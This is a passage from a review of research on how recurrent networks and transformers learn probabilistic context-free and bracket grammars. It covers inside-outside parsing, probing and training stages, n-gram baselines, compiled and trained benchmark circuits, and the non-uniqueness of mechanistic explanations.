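When a recurrent network learned Reber's grammar from 21 strings, it relied first on the frequency of each letter, then on pairs of letters, and later on longer runs. Transformers trained on context-free grammars often go through similar stages. These grammars help answer the question because the experimenter can calculate the best possible predictions both for a learner that knows all the rules and for one that knows only short runs of letters.

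### A grammar with probabilities

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives every rule a probability. In the two-level example below, S stands for a whole string, P and Q stand for phrases, and A, B and C are letters.

| Symbol | What it can become |
|---|---|
| S | P Q (probability 1/2) or Q P (1/2) |
| P | A B (1/2) or A B C (1/2) |
| Q | C A (3/4) or C C B (1/4) |

To make a string, one chooses a rule for S and then a rule for each phrase. Choosing P Q for S, ABC for P and CA for Q gives ABCCA, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16. The string contains only letters, so a learner has to work out where the phrases are. This can be hard because the same letters can belong to different phrases. ABC is a P in ABCCA, but in ABCA only AB is a P, and the C belongs to the Q that follows.

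### The inside-outside algorithm

Suppose we see only the first four letters of a five-letter string, ABCC. The string must start with a P, because no Q starts with A, but the P could be AB or ABC. The inside-outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, calculates how likely each is.

1. For each stretch of the string, calculate the probability that each phrase symbol would produce it. A hidden letter matches anything. P produces AB with probability 1/2 and ABC with probability 1/2. Q produces C? with probability 3/4 (as CA) and CC? with probability 1/4 (as CCB).
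2. Combine short stretches into longer ones. S can produce the string as AB + CC?, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16, or as ABC + C?, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16. The total is 1/4. This completes the inside pass.
3. Work back down from S. For each possible phrase, calculate the probability of producing everything around it. For ABC as a P, this is 1/2 (for the rule P Q) × 3/4 (for C?) = 3/8. This is the outside pass.
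4. Multiply the inside and outside values for each phrase and divide by the total. For ABC, this gives (1/2 × 3/8) / (1/4) = 3/4.

There is therefore a 75 per cent chance that ABC is a phrase, and the same chance that the hidden letter is A. Otherwise the letter is B.

The outside pass is needed because the inside pass also finds stretches that look like phrases but cannot be part of a complete string. In ABCA, the letters ABC could be a P, but that would leave a single A, which is not a phrase, so the outside value of ABC is zero.

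The algorithm saves its results for short stretches of a string and reuses them for longer ones, a technique called dynamic programming, so it doesn't have to list every possible way of dividing the string into phrases. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the text comes from a grammar of this kind, no method can predict a hidden word better, on average, than this algorithm. A network that predicts equally well may still use another method.

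### Phrase symbols inside a trained transformer

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on seven much larger grammars, whose strings could be up to 729 letters long. Most of the grammars had only three letters and three phrase symbols at each level, so their strings were highly ambiguous. The researchers trained the networks only on the letters, then trained linear probes to predict which phrase symbol each letter came from at each level of the grammar.

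On the hardest grammar, probes on the trained network were 100 per cent accurate for the smallest phrases and 85.9 per cent accurate for the largest ones below the whole string. Probes on a network with random weights were 71.3 and 68.6 per cent accurate. The trained network's activations therefore contained information about phrases that the random network's did not. But the random baseline was high, and on another grammar it reached 92.8 per cent for the largest phrases.

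Allen-Zhu and Li also found that attention tended to link the end of one phrase to the end of a neighbouring one, which a network would need to do to combine the two into a larger phrase. They concluded that the networks used something like dynamic programming, but could not tell which version, because the number of ways to carry out the algorithm grows exponentially with the length of the string.

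Their probes do not settle whether the network learned the grammar's rules or its local statistics. In one comparison, they trained a variant whose attention was fixed in advance to average over earlier letters in windows of various lengths. This network could not direct its attention to the ends of phrases, yet the probes read the largest phrases from it with 93.5 per cent accuracy, better than from the standard network. Probes can therefore read phrase symbols from networks that compute quite differently, and the network may not use those symbols at all.

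Zhao and colleagues tested for the inside-outside algorithm more directly. They trained transformers to fill in hidden words in text from a grammar based on English, then trained probes to predict the probabilities that the algorithm assigns to possible phrases. The best probe's predictions correlated 0.93 with the true values for two-word phrases and 0.77 or 0.78 for ten-word phrases, depending on the transformer. However, the best probe was a small neural network, and a similar probe for sentence structure was also better than a linear one at memorising random labels.

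Zhao and colleagues' method for carrying out the full algorithm in a transformer would need about 1,600 attention heads (units that move information between positions) in each layer for this grammar. Their trained networks had at most 24. They also designed an approximate version that needs only 15. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives another construction, for grammars with a fixed number of levels. These constructions prove that a transformer could parse, but they don't prove that training produces one that does.

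### From pairs of letters to rules

These studies mostly examined networks after training. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (February 2026), Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart asked how a network could discover phrases during training and how many examples it would need.

Their grammars have L levels with v symbols at each. Every symbol above the lowest level has m₂ rules that replace it with two symbols and m₃ rules that replace it with three, all drawn at random. Each pair or triple that the rules produce has only one possible parent symbol. The strings are still ambiguous, because two neighbouring letters may be a whole phrase, part of a three-letter phrase, or the end of one phrase and the start of the next.

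The task is to identify a string's label, which is the symbol at the top of its tree. The training examples include the string and its label but none of the symbols in between. Parley and colleagues devised an algorithm that recovers the rules from correlations between the label and short runs of letters.

Suppose AB and BA are two ways of writing the same phrase, and this phrase is especially common in strings labelled 1. Both pairs will then have similar associations with label 1 and with every other label, so a learner can group them without ever seeing the phrase symbol. A triple may be associated with a label only through a pair inside it, so for triples the algorithm first subtracts the contribution of the pairs. It can then replace the letters with the phrases it has found and repeat the process one level up.

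The correlations have to stand out from random variation in the training set. Parley and colleagues calculated that the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to

(2 / p₂²)^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol splits into two parts instead of three. If L = 3, v = 8, m₂ = 2, m₃ = 16 and p₂ = 1/2, this comes to 64 × 8 × 16 × 4 = 32,768. The formula omits a constant factor, so this is only a rough scale. But the same grammar can produce more than 10¹⁶ different strings, so a learner that finds the rules needs to see only a minute fraction of them.

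The formula also predicts how the number of examples needed grows with v. If the experimenter doubles v in a three-level grammar and keeps the same proportion of pairs and triples legal, m₂ doubles and m₃ quadruples, so the learner needs 32 times as many examples. Results for convolutional networks, an older design that combines neighbouring items layer by layer, matched this prediction. Parley and colleagues tested transformers on less ambiguous grammars, where doubling v should require four times as many examples, and their results also matched.

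This agreement makes the proposed route plausible, but another learning method could need data in the same proportions. Parley and colleagues present the link to real networks as a conjecture because their algorithm does not describe how training adjusts weights. Their learner also had labels, which a language model lacks. Every letter in their grammars is the same number of levels below the top, which excludes languages like Dyck, where phrases can nest to any depth.

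The algorithm nevertheless blurs the distinction between fragments and rules, because it learns from the same kind of evidence as a person who remembers only which pairs are common. It also groups different pairs that have the same effect, which gives it phrases.

### What a transformer learns first

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, November 2026) followed transformers through training on a grammar of this type. The grammar had three levels with eight symbols each, and two-part and three-part splits were equally likely. The networks learned, without labels, to predict the last letter of each string from all the letters before it.

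Parley tested the transformers only on strings in which every phrase had three parts. These strings have 27 letters and make up about one in 10,000 of the training strings, so a network could hardly have learned them as a special case. The test loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. Parley had calculated in advance the loss of predictors with particular amounts of knowledge, and the plateaus matched these values.

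| Stage | Step at which Parley examined it | Knowledge that gives the same loss | Phrase that probes could now identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | Which letters tend to follow the previous two | – |
| 1b | 16,384 | The same, and that the last phrase has three letters | The three-letter phrase before the last |
| 2 | 262,144 | The rules of the lowest two levels | The three-letter phrase before that |
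| 3 | 2,097,152 | All the rules | The phrase made of the first nine letters |

The difference between the first two stages comes from an ambiguity like the one in ABCC?. A string that ends in XYZ may end with the three-letter phrase XYZ, or with the two-letter phrase YZ after another phrase that happens to end in X. If f is the proportion of possible pairs and triples that are legal, the loss for a predictor that cannot tell these apart is about

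ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2

and the loss for one that knows the phrase has three letters is about ln(vf). With v = 8 and f = 1/4, these formulas give 1.21 and 0.69, while guessing gives ln 8 = 2.08. The formulas are most accurate when there are many symbols.

The probes suggest how the network got from one stage to the next. At stage 1b, they could identify the three-letter phrase just before the last phrase. A network that recognises this phrase can tell where the last phrase begins, and therefore that it has three letters.

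Parley computed the target for stage 2 with a restricted version of the inside-outside algorithm, which used the correct rules for the lowest two levels and averaged over all possible rules above them. The target for stage 3 came from the full algorithm. From stage 1b onwards, each phrase became readable at the same stage as the improvement that required it.

The layers' roles also changed. Early in training, only the first few layers affected the prediction. By the end, probes could read the largest phrase from the middle layer onwards, and the later layers gradually improved the prediction of the last letter. This resembles an inside pass followed by an outside pass.

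But when Parley trained a three-layer network only on strings with three-part phrases, it reached practically the same final loss with a much simpler organisation, in which each layer added one level of the grammar. A loss that matches the full algorithm therefore does not show which computation the network performs. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, likewise describe two algorithms that solve grammars with fixed-length phrases, and found activity consistent with one or the other depending on the training data.

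Parley used one set of grammar settings and relied on probes, without testing whether changing the activations changed the predictions. The order of the stages is well supported because the losses and the probes agree, but the claim that the network performs the inside-outside algorithm is still an interpretation.

Other studies have found comparable stages. Doshi and colleagues report that transformers with too little data recover the rules only up to a certain level, which rises with the number of examples. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) followed a simplified transformer that had to estimate from each sequence which symbols tend to follow which. The transformer also stayed on long plateaus before it learned to use the previous two symbols. This happens because simpler solutions are nearly stationary points, where small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement,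 so training moves away from them slowly.

*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) tracked how a transformer grouped the symbols of an artificial grammar, and found that it formed broad categories before dividing them into finer ones. Learning therefore does not always proceed from small units to large ones, and the order may depend on whether the researcher measures phrases or categories of symbols.

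### Grammars without a fragment stage

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) showed that the stages also depend on the grammar. Each string consists of two phrases of two letters each, and a transformer predicts the fourth letter from the first three. The third letter is useful because it belongs to the same phrase as the fourth. The first two help only indirectly, because they are evidence about the first phrase, which in turn is evidence about the second.

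The experimenters could make a grammar dense, with many likely rules for each symbol, or sparse, with only a few. For each grammar, they calculated the lowest possible loss using only the third letter and the lowest possible loss using all three letters.

On dense grammars, the loss fell to the first value and stayed there. With 48 symbols, training had to run roughly a thousand times longer before the network began to use the other two letters. The first stage took a number of steps proportional to V, the number of symbols, and the second took a number proportional to V³, so the plateau gets longer as V grows.

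Sparse grammars produced no plateau. The network learned to use all three letters at about the same time, after a number of steps proportional to √V. The first two letters reduced the loss by more, relative to the first stage, than in the dense grammar, so a small contribution from them cannot explain the missing plateau.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta explain the two speeds with a simpler model, a table of scores for how likely each letter is to follow each other letter. They assume the common training method Adam, which changes each score faster when the signal in its updates is strong compared with the noise. In a sparse grammar, only about one sample in V contains the relevant first letter. This makes the signal V times weaker but the noise only √V times weaker, so learning takes √V times as long. In a dense grammar, the correlations are weak, but the scores also have less far to move,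 and these two effects cancel out. The remaining noise makes the time proportional to V. The argument does not cover the second stage, so nobody has yet derived the V³ scaling.

A network may learn a sparse grammar without a plateau because it memorises whole strings, not because it learns the rules faster. If each of 48 symbols had two likely rules, there would be only 48 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 likely strings, and a network that sees them repeatedly could memorise them. One attention layer was enough for the sparse grammar, but a network needed two to reach the lowest loss at an intermediate setting. This would fit memorisation, since a network that stores whole strings does not need to represent phrases as an intermediate step.

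Whether a transformer learns fragments or rules may therefore depend on the grammar and on how long the network has trained. On a dense grammar, a network at the plateau uses one neighbouring letter, but after training a thousand times longer it uses the whole string. On a sparse grammar, a researcher may never see a fragment stage.

The experiments on transformers show that fragment knowledge can lead to rules, but not that it does so in people. They therefore don't establish that Reber's participants were simply at an early stage, an explanation that would suit both sides of the dispute about human learning. The networks trained on far more strings than any participant studied, and they had to predict letters, which gives a learner a reason to keep improving. Perruchet and Pacteau also pointed out that people who trained for weeks had still mostly learned fragments and their positions.

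### n-gram predictors as null models

The baselines in these studies are null models, deliberately simple models that a richer explanation must outperform. The most common is the n-gram predictor, which predicts each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. For example, a bigram predictor uses one preceding symbol and a trigram predictor uses two. An n-gram predictor represents a learner that knows the statistics of n-symbol runs perfectly and knows nothing else.

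The two-level grammar at the start of this section has only eight strings, so we can calculate the predictors exactly by listing them all. The table shows how well each predictor predicts the last letter, and the probability it gives to B as the last letter of ABCCC?, where the grammar allows only B.

| Letters used | Average loss | Probability of B after ABCCC |
|---|---|---|
| None, only how often each letter comes last | 1.08 | 38% |
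| The previous letter (bigram) | 0.28 | 25% |
| The previous two (trigram) | 0.21 | 40% |
| The previous three (4-gram) | 0.14 | 100% |
| All letters and the rules | 0.14 | 100% |

A network with a loss below 0.21 must be using more than the previous two letters. But a loss of 0.14 does not show that it has found the phrases, because runs of four letters predict the last letter just as well. The re-analysis of Meulemans and Van der Linden's experiment had the same problem with people. Telling the two explanations apart would require a grammar in which more distant letters matter.

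A network can also have the same average loss as a trigram predictor but make different predictions. It is safer to compare their full sets of probabilities on each string, as Dienes compared people and models string by string. Researchers can save copies of the network during training and find which predictor each copy resembles most.

Parley's restricted version of inside-outside is a useful second kind of null model. It uses every visible letter but only the rules of the lowest levels. A network that has learned only two of a grammar's three levels may still outperform short n-gram predictors, and the restricted algorithm gives the loss such a network should have.

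Exact calculation is impossible for natural language because nobody has the grammar, and counting soon fails too. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens gives about 67 million possible pairs and 550 billion possible triples, so most triples never occur even in a large corpus. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with "tree-grams", n-gram predictors that combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, level by level, instead of storing a separate count for every sequence. The researcher can set n to limit how much preceding text the predictor uses and, separately, d to limit how much it can store.

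Das and colleagues trained tree-grams on simple children's stories. Up to about n = 8, tree-grams matched the best available estimate of how well the preceding tokens can predict the next one. With longer contexts, up to the maximum of 32, deep transformers did better. Part of that gap may be due to how Das and colleagues trained the tree-grams, so it does not measure exactly how much transformers gain from more complex structure.

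Tree-grams are also an imperfect stand-in for fragment knowledge, because they build larger units out of smaller ones. If a transformer does no better than a tree-gram with n = 8, it probably gains little from tokens outside that window, but it may still be using phrases within it. A tree-gram's units are not a grammar of English either. When Das and colleagues trained a model that could combine tokens in 36,720 ways, it came to rely mostly on a small number of them, but which ones depended on the random seed.

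An n-gram model can also supply the training data for a control network. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) compared networks trained on strings from a hierarchical grammar with networks trained on n-gram data. Only the networks trained on the grammar's strings developed certain internal activity known from large language models, such as attention patterns that help continue a repeated sequence. A network trained on n-gram data could also serve as a control for phrase probes, the way a network trained on scrambled strings could for probes of bracket depth.

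## Does knowing the grammar reveal the network's mechanism?

Reber at first assumed that people had learned his grammar, but they made too many mistakes to know all of it. A transformer can predict a formal language almost perfectly, yet studies of bracket languages give good reasons to doubt that it must therefore contain the grammar in a recognisable form.

### Solving brackets without a stack

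A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. After `([]`, that is the round one, so only `)` can close it. A researcher who expected a transformer to imitate a stack would look for attention directly from each position to the most recent unclosed bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed such patterns in trained networks in 2020.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that this is only one of many solutions. In a two-layer transformer whose first layer has computed each bracket's type and depth, the second layer can attend equally to every earlier position and still choose the right bracket.

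The trick is to make matching brackets cancel. Suppose the second layer turns each opening bracket into a list of numbers, and turns its closing partner into the same list with the signs reversed. For the string `([]`, the contributions are:

| Bracket | Contribution |
|---|---|
| `(` at depth 1 | +a |
| `[` at depth 2 | +b |
| `]`, its partner | −b |
| Total | a |

Only the open round bracket is left in the total. If several brackets are open, each adds a contribution that also records its depth, so the rest of the layer can pick out the deepest. Attention averages the contributions instead of summing them, but a later step rescales the result, so this makes no difference.

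Uniform attention is a special case. The amount of attention that one position pays to another depends on a score, and Wen and colleagues' balance condition concerns the scores of a matching pair:

score of opening bracket − score of its partner = the same value for every closing bracket that looks back at the pair

If the opening bracket gets twice as much attention as its partner, the pair still cancels as long as the partner's vector is twice as large. This works only if the attention ratio is the same at every position the network attends from. Apart from that constraint, the attention can follow almost any pattern.

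Under some technical assumptions, a network of this kind must meet the condition to be right at every length. Repeatedly inserting `[]` into a string does not change which bracket has to close next, but if each pair left a small remainder, the remainders would eventually outweigh the information about the open bracket. Approximate cancellation can be enough for a network that only has to handle strings of limited length.

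*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes another solution, for one type of bracket nested at most two deep. The network first marks adjacent brackets that match, then ignores them and matches the rest. In `(())(()())`, it finds the three inner pairs first, then the two outer ones.

### What training finds

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets to see which solutions training produces. The strings had fewer than 28 brackets, of two types, with at most four open at once. Every network chose the right closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time. But their attention patterns varied with the random starting weights, the learning rate and the position encoding, and most did not look like a stack. Networks whose attention the researchers fixed to be uniform scored above 99 per cent.

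To measure the variation, Wen and colleagues added up the squared differences between two networks' attention weights on the same string. Across 40 random starting points, the average on `[[[[]]]](((())))` was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for networks without it. Random attention patterns gave 2.85, so the trained networks resembled each other only slightly more than random patterns did.

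A difference on this measure does not necessarily mean that two networks use different algorithms, because they could distribute attention differently over positions that contribute nothing and otherwise do the same thing. The variation also fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to supply each bracket's type and depth in a particular code. Training may therefore produce similar attention patterns when the design is more constrained, even though the theory still allows many others.

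Reading a network's weights has a similar problem. Wen and colleagues proved that a large enough transformer with random weights almost certainly contains an approximation of any given smaller transformer, which can be uncovered by setting some of the weights to zero. Two networks that do different things can therefore come from the same random network and have identical weights in any one matrix a researcher chooses to inspect. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces such pairs. They use it to argue against "myopic" interpretation, their term for examining one component at a time, and not against attempts to follow the whole computation.

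Later research has found bracket networks that do use the expected attention. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on harder languages, with 20 to 40 types of bracket and up to 18 open at once. In the second layer, about 98 per cent of a closing bracket's attention went to its opening partner. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4 points. The blocking experiment is much better evidence than a picture of the attention pattern, because it shows that the network's answers depend on the link.

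Sharma and colleagues could also read depth from the network with a probe, but removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy on the harder languages. They concluded that the network encodes depth without using it for prediction. However, their test measured only whether the network chose the right type of closing bracket, and a network that can find the matching opening bracket does not need depth for that. Depth matters more for deciding whether the string can end. The probes also read the last layer's output, after attention had found the matching bracket. When the researchers instead removed probe directions from the attention score calculation, attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 points.

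Even here, training did not always find the same solution. One network with different starting weights reached similar accuracy by looking up the partner in the first layer instead of the second. The two studies used different languages and amounts of training, so comparing them does not explain why stack-like attention was common in one and rare in the other.

### Features that match the grammar

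In 2024, Menon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and also found that a network can contain information it doesn't use. One latent acted as a counter for arithmetic expressions but had no effect on how many expressions the network wrote. It was one of several latents that matched a variable in the grammar. On the bracket language, one latent became active only above a certain depth. Others took a few distinct values, and the value at an opening bracket determined the value at the matching closing bracket. On the fragment of English, they found latents for every part of speech.

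They then set the adjective latent to a range of values while the network generated sentences. The proportions of adjectives, nouns and other parts of speech hardly changed, and neither did the proportion of grammatical sentences. Latents for other parts of speech gave similar results.

The autoencoders were also very sensitive to their settings. Menon and colleagues replaced the network's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and counted how many of the bracket strings it then produced were legal. For autoencoders that allowed a fixed number of active latents, an average of 50 per cent were legal with one method of scaling the data and 0.06 per cent with another. An autoencoder could evidently contain a recognisable latent for depth and still lose much of the information the network needed to produce legal strings.

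Menon and colleagues proposed a change to training that encourages latents to affect the output, and early tests often produced latents with the expected effects. Researchers have since changed the design of sparse autoencoders, so these failures are mainly of historical interest. But a researcher who finds a latent for depth in a newer autoencoder still has to check whether it affects the output.

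### Compiling a program into a network

Researchers can write the mechanism themselves instead of guessing at it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to match a transformer's operations. RASP instructions that change the value at each position separately become feed-forward steps, while those that select positions and average their values become attention.

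One of Lindner and colleagues' examples calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. The program has three steps:

1. Write 1 at every position that contains an x and 0 everywhere else.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the 1s and 0s over the selected positions.

On the string xacx, it gives these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
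| Is this an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve hold the input, including the letter and its position, one holds whether the letter is an x (1 or 0), and one holds the fraction of x's so far. The network has two layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The first attention step and the last feed-forward step do nothing. The first feed-forward step reads the letter and writes the 1 or 0, and the second attention step averages these values over all positions so far. An interpretability tool is wrong if it reports that any other component matters.

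Tracr can also compile a program that checks brackets, but a trained network may check them differently. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports finding a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language. It does not compare this circuit with the RASP algorithm for the same task, and notes that it is unclear whether transformers learn such algorithms in practice.

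Compiled networks are also unusual in that most of their weights are zero. Each program variable has its own numbers in the activations, whereas ordinary networks seem to use the same numbers for many features. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training them to compress their activations into fewer numbers. The network that counts x's then needed six numbers instead of 14. It kept the variables that mattered and dropped the information about which other letter was present.

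The same method failed on a program that sorts numbers by working out each number's place in the sorted list and then moving it there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its internal activity no longer matched the program's. The compiled network had stored each place as a separate yes-or-no entry, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number on a scale. Lindner and colleagues had frozen all the original weights and penalised differences from the original activity at every layer, but a little training still changed how the network represented the answer, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

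### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) objected that a tool tuned on such strange networks might not work well on ordinary ones. They kept the program's structure but set the weights by training.

Suppose a program counts opening and closing brackets separately and subtracts one count from the other. The researcher assigns each count to a component of a new network. During training, the researcher runs the network on `(()` but replaces the activity of the opening-bracket component with its activity on `((((`. The same replacement in the program changes the opening count from 2 to 4, so the program returns 4 − 1 = 3. If the network gives a different answer, training adjusts its weights. Over many replacements, the component has to take on the role that the program gives it.

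An earlier version of this method never altered components without an assigned role, so they could help compute the answer unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also replaces the activity of these components and penalises the network if its answer changes. In tests on 16 programs, unassigned components still affected the output of networks trained with the earlier method, but had little effect in those trained with the stricter one.

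The collection now contains 86 networks. One follows a simplified circuit for completing a sentence with a name, and the other 85 follow compiled programs. Of those programs, 59 came from *TracrBench*, which used language models to write them.

Gupta and colleagues gave two reasons to think their networks are realistic. In an example they plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. They also ran ACDC, a method that finds a circuit by removing connections one at a time and keeping those that matter. The results for ordinary networks were more similar to those for their networks than to those for compiled ones.

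Some differences remained. The new networks' outputs responded very weakly to small changes in their internal activity. This could explain why ACDC beat two methods that rely on such responses, although a third method that also uses them did about as well as ACDC. The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. Unassigned components also affected the output when the researchers set them to zero instead of replacing their activity. Gupta and colleagues acknowledged that the intended circuits might not be entirely accurate, but noted that many researchers consider this use of zeros unreliable.

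Gupta and colleagues also accepted that their networks are tiny and perform only one task each. They defended the collection as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a tool that fails on these networks will not give faithful results on large language models. Lindner and colleagues likewise described tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar, not a full validation. Both arguments assume that the built networks are at least as easy to interpret as real ones. Their small size makes this plausible, but a method that depends on small changes might fail on Gupta and colleagues' networks and still work on an ordinary one.

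### Explaining 84 known circuits

Most tests on built networks check whether a tool finds the right components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out what the components do. It uses 84 of the InterpBench networks, leaves out the well-known name-completion circuit in case the language models remembered it, and describes all 163 components using the original programs.

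Each component also has one of five labels. In the network that counts x's, the feed-forward step that detects an x is an "indicator", and the attention step that calculates the fraction is an "aggregator". The language model receives the circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs. It examines one component at a time, proposes a role, writes code to test that role by intervening on the network, and tries again if the test refutes it.

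| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label for the component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The label scores overstate how well the models explained the components. Khan and colleagues classed 72 of the 163 components as "mappers", so a model that always gave this answer would score 44 per cent. Qwen chose the right label two-thirds of the time but usually could not say what the component did. The stronger models usually began with ideas that fitted their observations. They went wrong more often afterwards, by designing incomplete tests, writing code that failed or never settling on an explanation.

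Two language models graded each description, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower grade. On a sample of ten tasks, these grades agreed well with human judges' grades.

To test the approach on a network that nobody built to a plan, Khan and colleagues applied it to a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight of the ten components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. These results are encouraging, but no program exists for this circuit, so the correct answers depend on researchers' own analysis of the model.

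### Different circuits for the same task

Grading an explanation against a known program assumes that the program is the only correct answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rejects this assumption. The researchers searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes sentences with the right name, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit produced the right name every time when the researchers set all connections outside it to zero.

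Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits for the task, including one with only three connections. They could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of those connections. They concluded that the normal network contains several mechanisms that can each do the task.

Their own figures leave room for doubt. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the model then chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, about what it would score by guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the network is switched off. Wen and colleagues' proof also shows that choosing which weights to keep can make even a random network do a particular task. A search that finds a successful circuit may therefore have partly created it. Running the same search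 on an untrained GPT-2 would help to show how much of the circuit's success comes from the search.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from circuits that looked different. The model's task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D and later A B C, it should predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare tokens were larger, and repeated searches gave different circuits even when the tokens were equally common.

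The circuits nevertheless seemed to do the same thing. Connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99 per cent of the performance. The researchers could also swap internal activity between common and rare tokens without disrupting the computation.

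A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect differences that exist. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy an answer from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. In six networks that used different components for the two rules, the method detected differences in both the circuits and what they did. For the same reason, the failed transfers that Rai and colleagues reported between versions of a task are better evidence of separate mechanisms than a lack of shared connections would be.

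The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mechanism. Chen and colleagues count two sets of connections as two mechanisms if they barely overlap, while Makou and colleagues count them as one if they are interchangeable. Psychologists face a similar choice when two people remember different fragments of the same strings, because the fragment account explains both in the same way even though their memories differ.

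Even the amount of overlap can depend on how the researcher measures it. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one trained with 75 per cent of its weights kept at zero. The overlap between the two networks' circuits was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections, but high when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads.

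But many of the heads had tied scores. A fixed rule for breaking ties tends to pick the same heads in both networks, whatever those heads do. If all 1,024 heads in each network were tied, taking the first ten from each would give a perfect match, while taking ten at random from each would give an average overlap of 0.1 heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

Other findings were more robust. Some proofs required the network to combine several rules, and Sheng and Fu identified components that it used for these proofs but not for the individual rules. In a network with mostly zero weights, disabling these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but preserved most of the accuracy on single rules. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

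### Is there only one correct explanation?

A tiny example from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how one network can contain two correct circuits with nothing in common. It uses the operation XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the values of six components with XOR:

| Component | Value |
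|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

The last five components cancel out, so the output is always x₂. The component v₁ produces this output by itself, and v₂ and v₄ produce it together, because x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂ is also x₂. Every part of each circuit is necessary. Choosing v₁ because it is smaller expresses a preference for simple explanations, and does not show that the other circuit is wrong.

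*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the possible explanations of a network trained to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers tested every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret the units as simple logical operations such as AND and OR.

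They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for each in the network. An algorithm could compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", for example, or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". They found both algorithms, in a total of 159 places. All these matches passed the usual test perfectly, since changing a unit's activity had the same effect on the network as changing the corresponding value had on the algorithm.

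Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, presumably because each unit had to compute more, but still left more than one. These networks are far simpler than a transformer, and many of the explanations may differ only in minor ways. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

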